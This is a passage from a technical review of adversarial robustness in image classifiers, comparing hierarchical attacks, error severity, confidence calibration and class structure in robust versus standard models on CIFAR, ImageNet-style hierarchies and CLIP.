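GHA and NHA both aim at distant classes, but they treat a mild error differently. The earlier cat image has logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog, −1 for car and −2 for truck. If an attack lowers only the cat logit, to 0, the label becomes dog. The GHA@2 loss, which leaves dog out, rises from 0.02 to 0.41, so this counts as good progress. The NHA@1 loss only rises from 0.02 to 0.05 because the dog logit keeps the animal group's score high. GHA can therefore end in a mild error by accident, while NHA has to lower the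 whole group's logits.

The next table shows how this worked on a robust model trained with ε = 4/255. Jeanneret and colleagues average severity over all errors, including images that the model got wrong before the attack. The table excludes those images by calculation from the paper's accuracies and averages, so it covers only predictions that the attack changed from right to wrong.

| Attack | Changed labels per 100 images | Mean height of the new errors |
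|---|---|---|
| LHA@1 | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| PGD | 19.1 | 3.2 |
| GHA@3 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| GHA@6 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| NHA@3 | 15.0 | 4.3 |
| NHA@6 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Severe errors are harder to produce. NHA@6 is designed to move an image into another kingdom, but it changes fewer than half as many labels as PGD does. Many of the new labels also stay in the same kingdom; otherwise the mean height would be 7. LHA@5, which leaves the most distant classes out of the loss, was no weaker than PGD. It cut accuracy to 12.2%, compared with 12.3% for PGD. Ordinary attacks on this model evidently don't rely on classes from other kingdoms.

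Jeanneret and colleagues also put the NHA@3 loss into AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks. The mean height over all errors reached 4.3 for the model trained with ε = 4/255 and 4.9 for the model trained with 8/255, compared with 3.2 and 3.7 under PGD. In this test they also attacked images classified as the wrong species but in the right group at height 3, which raises the average.

### Severity and the training budget

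The result most relevant to the claim about semantic errors is for images without any attack. Jeanneret and colleagues trained robust models with three budgets, and the errors on these images became more severe as the budget grew. They did not train a standard model (the one they call "Standard" is adversarially trained), so the first row below comes from one that Bertinetto and colleagues had trained on the same dataset, with the same architecture and largely the same recipe.

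| Training ε | Accuracy, unchanged | Mean mistake height, unchanged | Accuracy, PGD | Mean mistake height, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 56.0% | 2.43 | – | – |
| 4/255 | 31.4% | 3.21 | 12.3% | 3.20 |
| 6/255 | 24.9% | 3.44 | 7.1% | 3.44 |
| 8/255 | 19.7% | 3.76 | 4.3% | 3.71 |

The rows differ in more than the budget. Jeanneret and colleagues picked the settings that gave the best robust accuracy for each budget, so the attack's step size is different in the 6/255 row. The 4/255 and 8/255 rows have the same step size, and severity still rises by 0.55 between them. The standard model's figures come from the test set and the others from the validation set, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.78. Models trained with TRADES showed a smaller rise, from 3.33 to 3.59.

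The PGD columns add little information because most errors under attack occur on images that the model already misclassified without the attack. For the 4/255 model, these images account for 69 of the 88 errors per 100 images.

Less accurate models tend to make more severe errors, so low accuracy may explain part of the severity, but it cannot explain all of it. In another experiment from the same paper, a robust model that had learned the coarse classes first had an accuracy of 26.4% and a mean height of 2.97. The comparable model without this preparation was more accurate, at 29.6%, but its errors were more severe, at 3.25. A fairer test would compare robust models with a standard model deliberately weakened to the same accuracy.

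The results on CIFAR-100 are similar. The table below uses the class and superclass accuracies that Ma and colleagues report for a standard and a robust ResNet-50, with a 200-step untargeted attack at ε = 8/255. Counts are per 100 images, and a severe error is a prediction outside the image's superclass.

| Images | Model | Errors | Severe errors | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Standard | 26.8 | 17.4 | 65% |
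| Unchanged | Robust | 41.4 | 30.2 | 73% |
| Attacked | Standard | 100.0 | 75.1 | 75% |
| Attacked | Robust | 79.1 | 63.0 | 80% |

On unchanged images, the robust model makes severe errors more often than the standard model, both per image and as a share of its errors, which agrees with Abreu and colleagues. Under attack, it makes fewer severe errors per image, but they are a slightly larger share of its errors. Ma and colleagues also list within-superclass shares for CIFAR-100 separately, and in that list the robust model's share is about two points higher than the standard model's. The list does not match the accuracies, so it may describe different networks. Their CIFAR-10 figures are consistent, and the two models differ by only one point on unchanged images.

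### Learning the coarse classes first

Jeanneret and colleagues' defence, Curriculum for Hierarchical Adversarial Training (CHAT), starts training on the three kingdoms and moves down the tree one level at a time. Each stage uses ordinary adversarial training with the labels of that level. The last stage, on species, takes 65% of the training steps.

When training moves to a finer level, the last layer needs weights for the new classes. CHAT copies them from the parent class, so all the species in a genus start with the same w_k, and only later training makes them differ. This builds the class relations into the classifier's starting weights at each level.

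On the test set, CHAT raised accuracy under the hierarchical attacks by an average of 1.85 points and lowered mean mistake height by an average of 0.17. Training also replayed each batch of images eight times for the models with the curriculum, compared with six for the others. A second experiment kept these settings the same, with ε = 4/255.

| Training | Accuracy, unchanged | Height, unchanged | Accuracy, PGD | Height, PGD |
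|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 29.6% | 3.25 | 11.1% | 3.25 |
| Curriculum, new weights at each level | 34.0% | 3.04 | 11.9% | 3.05 |
| CHAT | 34.1% | 2.98 | 12.2% | 3.01 |

Most of the improvement comes from the order of the labels, and copying the weights adds a little. CHAT also makes fewer errors overall, so it avoids the misleading gains that Karthik and colleagues found. Adversarial training therefore need not make errors this severe, though a curriculum that uses the hierarchy explicitly closed only about a third of the gap to the standard model's 2.43.

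### Separate networks for coarse and fine classes

Ma and colleagues split the task between several networks. In their hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) design, one network predicts the superclass z, and each superclass has its own network for telling its members apart. They train each network adversarially by itself, then multiply the outputs:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

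For CIFAR-100 this takes 21 networks. The table shows the percentage of images on which the worst-case targeted attack failed at ε = 8/255, for a single robust network and for HAR.

| Dataset | Training | Single network | HAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 72.0% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100 | PGD | 42.2% | 52.3% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 48.0% | 59.0% |
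| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 24.0% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 28.8% | 28.9% |

Ma and colleagues call the improvement significant, which is fair for the smaller problems. But on the full CIFAR-100 they ran this attack on only 1,000 images, so the two gains there were four images and one image. HAR with PGD training also reduced accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-100 images from 58.6% to 48.5%.

In this design, the animal and vehicle networks can override the coarse network's choice. Suppose the coarse network gives animals 0.55 and vehicles 0.45. If the animal network spreads its probability evenly over six animals, each ends up with about 0.09. If the vehicle network puts 0.9 on truck, truck ends up with about 0.41 and becomes the prediction. This may be why attacking all the networks together did more damage to the PGD-trained HAR model than attacking the coarse network alone (24.4% against 30.0%).

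Two simpler defences looked good until Ma and colleagues tried the worst-case attack. One adds a penalty for probability outside the right superclass:

$$L = -\log p_y - \log \sum_{k \in z} p_k$$

On CIFAR-10, this raised superclass accuracy from 78.0% to 81.1% under an untargeted attack on the same loss, but lowered it from 77.4% to 22.3% under the worst-case attack. The network apparently learned to resist the attack used in training without separating vehicles any further from animals.

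The other defence trains against attacks aimed at random classes outside the superclass, whereas Abreu and colleagues chose similar classes. On CIFAR-100 it raised superclass accuracy under an untargeted attack from 37.0% to 40.8%, but lowered worst-case superclass accuracy from 24.0% to 21.0%. A defence can therefore make errors under untargeted attacks milder while making severe errors easier to force.

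### Hierarchies in vision-language models

More recent work applies the idea to CLIP, which can classify images without being trained on their classes. CLIP turns the image and phrases such as "a photo of a wolf" into lists of numbers called embeddings, then picks the class whose phrase has the embedding closest to the image's. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, found that earlier methods of adversarial training left CLIP vulnerable to attacks on superclasses, because those methods train only against attacks on individual classes.

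Their method writes a phrase for every level, such as wolf, canine and carnivore. On the image side, it averages the embeddings of several wolf photographs to represent "wolf", then averages wolves and dogs to represent "canine". A single perturbation per image attacks all the levels together:

$$\max_\delta \sum_{l=0}^{L} \left(1 - \frac{l}{L+1}\right) L_{CE}^{(l)}(x + \delta)$$

Level 0 is the individual class and L is 5, so an error at the class level counts six times as much as one at the top level. The method also perturbs the phrases during training.

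Dong and colleagues place the embeddings in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of classes in a tree also grows exponentially from root to leaves, so the tree fits there with little distortion. General classes go near the centre and specific ones near the edge.

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 15 datasets with AutoAttack at ε = 1/255, a much smaller budget than in the CIFAR experiments. The baseline, TeCoA, is an earlier method that does not use the hierarchy. The third row comes from a supplement where they tuned an ordinary-space version separately for each level.

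| Method | Class accuracy under attack | Superclass accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 37.6% | 47.2% |
| Hierarchy in ordinary space | 38.2% | 55.4% |
| The same, tuned for each level | 39.9% | 56.0% |
| Hierarchy in hyperbolic space | 42.7% | 57.1% |

Training on superclasses alone produces most of the superclass gain, and hyperbolic space mainly helps with the individual classes. The exact weighting of the levels hardly matters, because equal weights lower class accuracy under attack by less than one point.

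The superclass comparison by Dong and colleagues shows that robustness at the class level carries over only partly to the superclass level, and that training on both levels improves both. Because the comparison starts from an already robust model, it cannot show whether adversarial training weakened CLIP's class relations. Dong and colleagues also test superclass prediction as a separate task, so these figures do not measure how often a wrong class label falls outside the right superclass.

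## How confident robust models are when they are wrong

On average, robust models are less confident in their errors than standard models. They still make confident errors, especially when an attacker aims for them. The average covers all errors, so it does not directly test the strong form of the claim, that robust models are confident when they predict implausible classes.

### Robust models and their standard counterparts

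Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, collected 71 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and compared them with standard models of the same architectures. The models classify CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet images. Overconfidence here means a model's average confidence over the predictions it gets wrong:

$$o = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{\hat{y}} \mid \hat{y} \neq y\,\right]$$

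where ŷ is the predicted class. They measured it on unchanged images, under PGD, and under Squares, an attack that makes random changes until the label flips. Robust models were less overconfident on all three datasets. They were also less confident in their correct predictions. Under PGD, the standard CIFAR models were more confident when wrong than when right.

Low confidence is most useful as a warning if it occurs mainly on wrong predictions. Grabinski and colleagues tested whether it does using AUC, the probability that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5. The table shows their results for two CIFAR-10 architectures.

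| Architecture | Training | Unchanged | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

On unchanged images, the standard models' confidence predicted their errors slightly better than the robust models' confidence predicted theirs. Under PGD attacks, the standard models' confidence was worse than guessing, while the robust models' confidence remained informative.

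These models differ in more than adversarial training. Some of the robust models, but none of the standard ones, had extra training data. Architecture also matters, since two unusual designs had very low confidence with both standard and adversarial training.

Grabinski and colleagues also measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 0.8. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

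$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. For unchanged CIFAR-10 images, they report an average ECE of 0.67 for standard models and 0.19 for robust ones. The standard figure is hard to believe. Most of these models are right about 95% of the time, so even with a confidence of 1 on every image their ECE would be only 0.05. The paper's definition includes an exponent that can give the worst-calibrated predictions more weight, which may explain the number. On CIFAR-100 under PGD, the robust models' ECE was no lower (0.23 against 0.22). The overconfidence results do not depend on ECE.

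### Calibration across more architectures

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) used a collection of 326 ImageNet models to test whether robust models are better calibrated. Among ResNets like those in the earlier study, robust models were again better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.09 compared with 0.27 for standard models. But in a more varied set of 11 model pairs, calibration was slightly worse after adversarial training. The error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068 on a different scale that combines ECE with a second measure, though the evidence for a difference was weak (p < 0.2). Across all 326 models, they found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration.

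These results are compatible with lower overconfidence, because calibration error also counts underconfidence. A model that is right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 60% is poorly calibrated because it is underconfident. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training corrects overconfident errors but does not address underconfidence. In its example, a standard ResNet-50 still labels a perturbed photograph of a Samoyed dog correctly, but with a confidence of only 2.3%.

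Robust models can also be less confident on misleading images that contain no adversarial perturbation. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes collages made from pieces of six images, none of which the network had assigned to a chosen target class. A standard ResNet-50 assigned the collage to the target for 71.0% of classes, and the target's average probability was 0.62. For a robust ResNet-50, the figures were 42.9% and 0.19. The robust network still made some confident errors, giving the target a probability above 0.5 for 11.3% of classes.

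### What the attack maximises

A network's confidence in its errors depends partly on the attack. At a decision boundary, the top two classes have equal probability, so neither can be above 0.5. An attack that stops there, such as DeepFool, leaves confidence low even if a longer attack could bring it close to 1. PGD continues past the boundary. This difference may explain why the standard models' confidence was still informative under Squares, which stops when the label flips, but not under PGD.

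PGD typically maximises cross-entropy. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) point out in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that this minimises the probability of the true class, however the rest is divided among the other classes, so it does not directly maximise confidence in a wrong class. Suppose one perturbation of a cat image gives probabilities of 0.01 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.49 for truck, and another gives 0.05 for cat, 0.94 for dog and 0.01 for truck. The first has the higher loss (4.6 against 3.0), but the second produces the more confident error.

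Stutz and colleagues therefore maximise the highest wrong-class probability:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{k \neq y} \; p_k(x+\delta)$$

They combined this with other attacks and kept the most confident adversarial example for each image. On SVHN, an adversarially trained network was only slightly less confident in these errors than in its correct answers on unchanged images. This shows that robust models can make confident errors, but it does not contradict the averages of Grabinski and colleagues, who did not search for the most confident error on each image.

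### How small logit changes limit confidence

If adversarial training makes a network's logits less sensitive to small perturbations, it also limits how confident an attack can make the network in a wrong class. Take a cat image with logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck, and suppose that no perturbation within ε can change any logit by more than Δ. The probability of truck is highest if its logit rises by Δ and the other two fall by Δ:

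$$p_{truck} \le \frac{e^{-1+\Delta}}{e^{-1+\Delta} + e^{3-\Delta} + e^{2-\Delta}}$$

The same calculation for dog gives the other column in this table.

| Largest logit change Δ | Highest probability of dog | Highest probability of truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

With Δ = 1, an attack can make the network fairly confident in dog but cannot make it predict truck. With Δ = 2, truck can at most tie with cat. With Δ = 5, an attack can make the network almost certain of either dog or truck. A network whose logits change little should therefore make less confident errors under attack, particularly in classes that start with low logits. But a small Δ does not lower the network's confidence if it already labels the unchanged image of the cat as a truck.

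The limit also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doubles Δ, which raises the highest probability of dog in the row for Δ = 1 from 0.73 to 0.88 without changing any label.

Robust models vary widely in confidence. Among the 19 robust CIFAR-10 models in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, two had an average confidence of 0.948, two never exceeded 0.51, and the other 15 averaged 0.666. The study did not include standard models for comparison.

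All four unusual models were less robust than they had seemed. Very large logits can make the loss round to zero, which leaves PGD without a gradient to follow. When the logits are all very similar, the loss hardly changes from one step to the next. One of the low-confidence models was 52.3% accurate under a cross-entropy attack, 18.3% when the attack rescaled the logits, and 7.5% under the study's full method. Low confidence under a weak attack is therefore not good evidence of low confidence under a better one.

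### Confidence that comes from the background

Some training methods deliberately use high-confidence predictions. They perturb an image in the opposite direction from an attack, which makes the network more confident in the true class. One method, UIAT, trains the network so that its outputs for attacked images resemble its outputs for these high-confidence images.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, used heat maps to see which parts of an image influenced the prediction. Boosting confidence shifted this influence from the object towards the background, more so after UIAT than after ordinary adversarial training. Stronger boosts also made overfitting worse. When their budget increased from 4/255 to 12/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 61.5% to 65.3% on training images but fell from 52.1% to 50.9% on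 test images.

DHAT runs the background of the boosted image through the network separately. It subtracts the background's logits z_B from those of the whole image and trains the network to match the result on attacked images. Another loss term makes the whole image's logits less similar to the background's. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, subtraction alone raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.4% to 49.5%, the other term alone raised it to 49.7%, and both together raised it to 50.3%.

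Backgrounds can also help. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell for some classes and stayed about the same or rose for others. Their method, HICAT, therefore subtracts only part of the background's logits:

$$z^* = z - w\,z_B, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

The weight w is different for each image. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10. The gap is the difference in robust accuracy between training and test images, in percentage points.

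| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 52.2% | 7.9 |
| DHAT | 53.1% | 3.5 |
| HICAT, w = 0.5 for every image | 53.0% | 4.9 |
| HICAT, one w per class | 53.7% | 3.2 |
| HICAT, one w per image | 54.6% | 2.9 |

Choosing the weight w for each image gives the best result here, but w may not measure whether a background is helpful. To train the estimator used to set w, Luo and colleagues compare the true class's probability for the whole image with its probability for the background alone. If the probability is higher for the whole image, they treat the background as helpful or neutral and subtract little of it. But adding the object should raise the probability even when the background is useless.

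The ablations also raise a doubt about HICAT's gain over DHAT. With a ResNet-18, the complete HICAT method has an accuracy of 79.28% on unchanged images, 57.21% under PGD and 50.25% under AutoAttack, exactly the same as the complete DHAT method in the earlier paper's ablation.

This evidence supports the claim about semantic errors only indirectly, because both papers look at confidence in the true class. For one photograph of a snowplow, HICAT raised that confidence to 90.4%, from 70.4% with DHAT. Neither paper shows that the wrong predictions were confident. But if a network's confidence in "aeroplane" comes largely from blue sky, it could plausibly be confident when it labels a bird an aeroplane.

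### Training for low confidence under attack

Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to be fully confident in the true class everywhere within ε and sets no target beyond it. Stutz and colleagues suggest that networks cannot extend this high confidence sensibly to larger or different perturbations. Their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), trains the network to be less confident as the perturbation grows. The network can then reject an attacked image instead of having to classify it correctly.

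Half of each training batch consists of unchanged images with one-hot labels. The other half consists of adversarial examples from the confidence-maximising attack, with a soft label, a target that spreads probability over several classes. For K classes, the target is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \, y_{onehot} + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

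With ten classes and ρ = 10, the value used in the paper, a perturbation one tenth the size of the budget gives λ = 0.35 and a target of 0.41 for the true class. At half the budget, the target is already about 0.1 for every class.

Stutz and colleagues illustrate the advantage of CCAT with two points of different classes that lie exactly ε apart. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to be confident in both classes at the same place, so even the best classifier gets one of the points wrong. CCAT trains the network to have low confidence on the perturbed versions, so it can classify both original points correctly.

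At test time, the network rejects predictions below a confidence threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the unchanged images it classifies correctly. The table shows error rates on attacked images that pass the threshold. Both networks trained on half unchanged and half attacked images, with ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.03.

| Dataset | Test attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
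|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, ε = 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, ε = 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT is clearly better against ℓ2 attacks, which neither network was trained on. On CIFAR-10, it is worse against the attack used in training and barely better against the larger ℓ∞ attack, but it makes fewer errors on unchanged images when no threshold is applied (10.1% versus 16.6%).

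It is also easy to overestimate CCAT's robustness from a single attack run. On SVHN, the strongest single run produced an error rate of 23.6%, but combining all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the increase was smaller, from 52.1% to 56.0%.

CCAT is designed to reduce confident errors, not to preserve relations between classes. Its soft label for a strongly perturbed image of a cat gives dog and truck the same probability. A network that learned this perfectly would make no confident semantic errors within the perturbation budget, but its outputs on strongly perturbed images would no longer show that cats are more like dogs than trucks.

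### Confidence in similar and distant classes

A full test of the claim about semantic errors would have to measure confidence separately for wrong classes that are similar to the true class and for those that are not. Grabinski and colleagues average over all errors, and Stutz and colleagues take the wrong class with the highest confidence, regardless of its similarity to the true class.

A model's average confidence in its errors can hide a difference between errors within the right superclass and errors outside it. Suppose one model makes 80 errors within the right superclass with a confidence of 0.50 and 20 outside it with a confidence of 0.95, for an average of 0.59. A second model with confidences of 0.65 and 0.35 for the same two groups has the same average, but only the first model, which is almost certain of its distant errors, fits the claim.

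As with severe errors, the number of highly confident errors per image matters as well as their share of all errors. A standard model that gets 5 of 100 unchanged images wrong, with 60% of those errors highly confident, makes three highly confident errors, the same number as a robust model that gets 15 wrong with 20% highly confident.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) comes closer to separating kinds of error. It uses one measure of uncertainty to identify errors caused by ambiguity between classes and another to identify errors caused by too little evidence. Under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255, its training method had the highest robust accuracy of those compared, a lower calibration error than existing methods, and uncertainty measures that identified errors better. But an image can be ambiguous between classes that are not close in meaning, such as a blurred photograph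 that could show a bird or an aeroplane.

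## What happens to class relations inside the network

Adversarial training seems to make broad groups of classes, such as animals and vehicles, more distinct inside a network while making similar classes harder to tell apart. Studies therefore report clearer class relations when they measure the groups, but lost structure when they measure how well single classes separate. The stage of training also matters, because features shared by several classes become more important until the network is at its most robust, then lose much of that importance.

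### One template per class

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, look for class relations in the weights of the whole network. The effect of these weights normally depends on the image, because activation functions switch parts of the network on and off. To get a description that is the same for every image, Bai and colleagues keep the trained weights but remove the activation functions and batch normalisation, a step that rescales the features. They also replace max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling. What remains is a linear map from pixels to logits:

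$$z_k = W_k \cdot x + c_k$$

W_k acts as a template for class k, with one number for every pixel value (3,072 for a CIFAR image), and c_k is a constant. Multiplying out all the layers to find W_k would be impractical. But the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the gradient of z_k with respect to any image is W_k itself. Bai and colleagues then compare the templates by the cosine of the angle between them:

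$$C_{ij} = \frac{W_i \cdot W_j}{\|W_i\| \, \|W_j\|}$$

In a robust network trained on CIFAR-10, this value is close to 1 for two animals or two vehicles and close to −1 for an animal and a vehicle. The matrix C therefore has two blocks, one for each superclass. The matrix of a standard network has no such blocks. The same difference appears on STL-10 and on subsets of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

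Values this close to 1 and −1 mean that the ten templates lie almost along a single line, with the animals at one end and the vehicles at the other. The linear map could separate animals from vehicles, but it could hardly tell a cat from a dog or show that a cat is more like a dog than like a frog. The full network can tell cats from dogs, so the linear map leaves out much of what the network does. Bai and colleagues give only an intuitive argument that the templates reflect the original network.

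A test on two small networks also supports the finding. These networks were linear from the start, so nothing had to be removed. The adversarially trained one still showed the blocks, although it classified only 29.2% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 39.5% for the standard one.

The other result comes from the features of the original, nonlinear networks. Bai and colleagues expressed the distance between two class centres, Z_a and Z_b, as a fraction of the largest distance from the first class to any other:

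$$F(a,b) = \frac{\|Z_a - Z_b\|}{\max_{c \ne a} \|Z_a - Z_c\|}$$

By this measure too, classes in the same superclass were closer together in the robust networks than in the standard ones. Errors under attack followed these groupings, as in the confusion matrices of Tian and colleagues. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also finds that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 confuses similar CIFAR-10 classes more often.

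### Strengthening the blocks

If the blocks help a network resist attacks, strengthening them should make the network more robust. Bai and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to adversarial training that pulls the logits of each superclass towards their average. They took the superclasses from the matrix C of an earlier robust network, so the method doesn't need a class hierarchy in advance. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training.

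| Training | Checkpoint | Unchanged | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Best | 84.2% | 50.1% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial | Last | 84.3% | 46.5% | 41.9% |
| With penalty | Best | 85.4% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| With penalty | Last | 85.5% | 47.8% | 43.2% |

The penalty raised every figure, but under AutoAttack the gain was only 0.6 points at the best checkpoint and 1.3 at the last. The penalty did not prevent robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy on test images late in adversarial training. From the best checkpoint to the last, accuracy under PGD fell by 4.8 points with the penalty and by 3.6 without it.

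The penalty also raised accuracy under standard training, from 92.8% to 93.5%, so its benefit is not specific to robust models. The benefit may not depend on class relations either, because pulling logits together tends to keep the network from becoming very confident, which could help whichever classes are grouped. Repeating the experiment with random groups would test this.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the groups carry over to unfamiliar classes. They trained networks on some of the classes in each CIFAR-100 superclass, then tested them on predicting the superclass of images from the remaining classes. For example, a network might learn "fish" from four kinds of fish and then be tested on a fifth. With four very different superclasses (fish, flowers, household electrical devices and people), a robust ResNet-18 classified 82.5% of the new images correctly, compared with 80.8%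 for a standard one. On the classes used in training, the standard network was better, at 90.9% against 87.9%.

This advantage is small and inconsistent. If the test used CIFAR-100's usual 100 test images per class, it had 400 images, and the two networks' scores differed by only seven images. When all four superclasses were groups of mammals and other animals, the robust network did slightly worse than the standard one (28.0% against 30.3%), and both were close to the 25% expected from guessing. These networks also trained with a budget of only 2/255. On another set of superclasses, the robust network beat the standard one at budgets up to 2/255 but did worse at 3/255.

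### Neighbours in feature space

Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation*. They argue that adversarial training disrupts the arrangement of unchanged images by pulling their features towards those of their attacked versions, which often lie among the wrong class.

The "topology score" measures the arrangement as the share of test images that get the right label when the k training images with the closest features vote on it. On CIFAR-100, the score fell as the TRADES weight β rose from 1 to 6, and the ranking of the networks was the same for every k tested between 5 and 50.

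The next table compares the score on unchanged images, with k = 30, with the network's ordinary accuracy.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Topology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 77.4% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 60.4% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 56.5% | 52.6% |

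The two columns never differ by more than four points. The score is therefore largely another measure of accuracy, which makes it hard to use as evidence for why accuracy falls. On CIFAR-100 the score falls somewhat more than accuracy (24.5 points against 20.9 for TRADES), so there may be some additional disruption. The standard network was a ResNet-18 and the robust ones were larger WideResNets, but the difference in size probably matters little, because a standard WideResNet was only 0.7 points more accurate than the ResNet-18.

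The topology score also does not depend on which wrong classes are nearby. If 10 of a cat image's 30 neighbours are cats, the vote is equally wrong whether the other 20 are all dogs or all trucks. The score therefore cannot show whether a network still represents cats as more similar to dogs than to trucks.

The findings of Mi and Bai can therefore both be true. Suppose a network has a single feature that averages 0 for cats, 4 for dogs and 20 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Choosing the nearest class centre gives the right label for 97.7% of cats. If the dog average moves to 1, only 69% of cats get the right label. But the distance from cats to dogs has shrunk from 20% to 5% of the distance from cats to trucks, so cats and dogs form a clearer group than before. Adversarial training may do something similar, since Terzi and colleagues found that it mainly harms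 distinctions between similar classes.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) also attribute lost accuracy to a mismatch inside the network, between images and their features. They infer this mismatch from an experiment in which weakening the training attacks on images near a decision boundary improved accuracy but barely affected robustness. They do not measure relations between classes.

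### Features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measure how much a network relies on cross-class features. Leaving out the constant, the logit of class i is a sum with one term for each feature. The list of these terms is the attribution vector:

$$A_i(x) = \left(w_{i1} h_1(x), \; \ldots, \; w_{in} h_n(x)\right)$$

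Here h_j(x) is the value of feature j and w_ij is the weight that class i gives it. Wei and colleagues attack every test image, then average the attribution vectors of all the images in class i to get A_i. They compare classes by the cosine between these averages and add up the positive values to get the class attribution similarity, or CAS:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\| \, \|A_j\|}, \qquad \mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max(C_{ij}, 0)$$

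A network with two classes, car and truck, might have three features: wheels, a rounded roof and a cargo bed. Cars have average feature values of (2, 2, 0) and trucks (2, 0, 2). If each class has a weight of 1 for the features it has and 0 for the other, the attribution vectors are also (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2). Their cosine is 4/8 = 0.5. CAS counts the pair in both directions and adds the cosines, so it is 1.

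Now suppose training cuts both classes' weight on wheels to 0.25. The attribution vectors become (0.5, 2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 2), so the cosine drops to 0.06 and CAS to 0.12. The network still detects wheels as before, and the centres of the two classes are the same distance apart. CAS measures how much the last layer uses shared features, so it can fall even when Bai and colleagues' feature distances do not change.

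With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so the highest possible CAS is 90. Because CAS adds up all the pairs, an overlap between cat and truck raises it as much as an overlap between cat and dog. Wei and colleagues also show the full matrices but do not compare them with a class hierarchy.

### The rise and fall of shared features

Wei and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. With ε = 8/255, robust accuracy on the test images peaked at epoch 108, shortly after they divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by ten. They repeated the experiment with two larger values of ε. Each cell gives CAS, with robust accuracy in brackets.

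| Stage of training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
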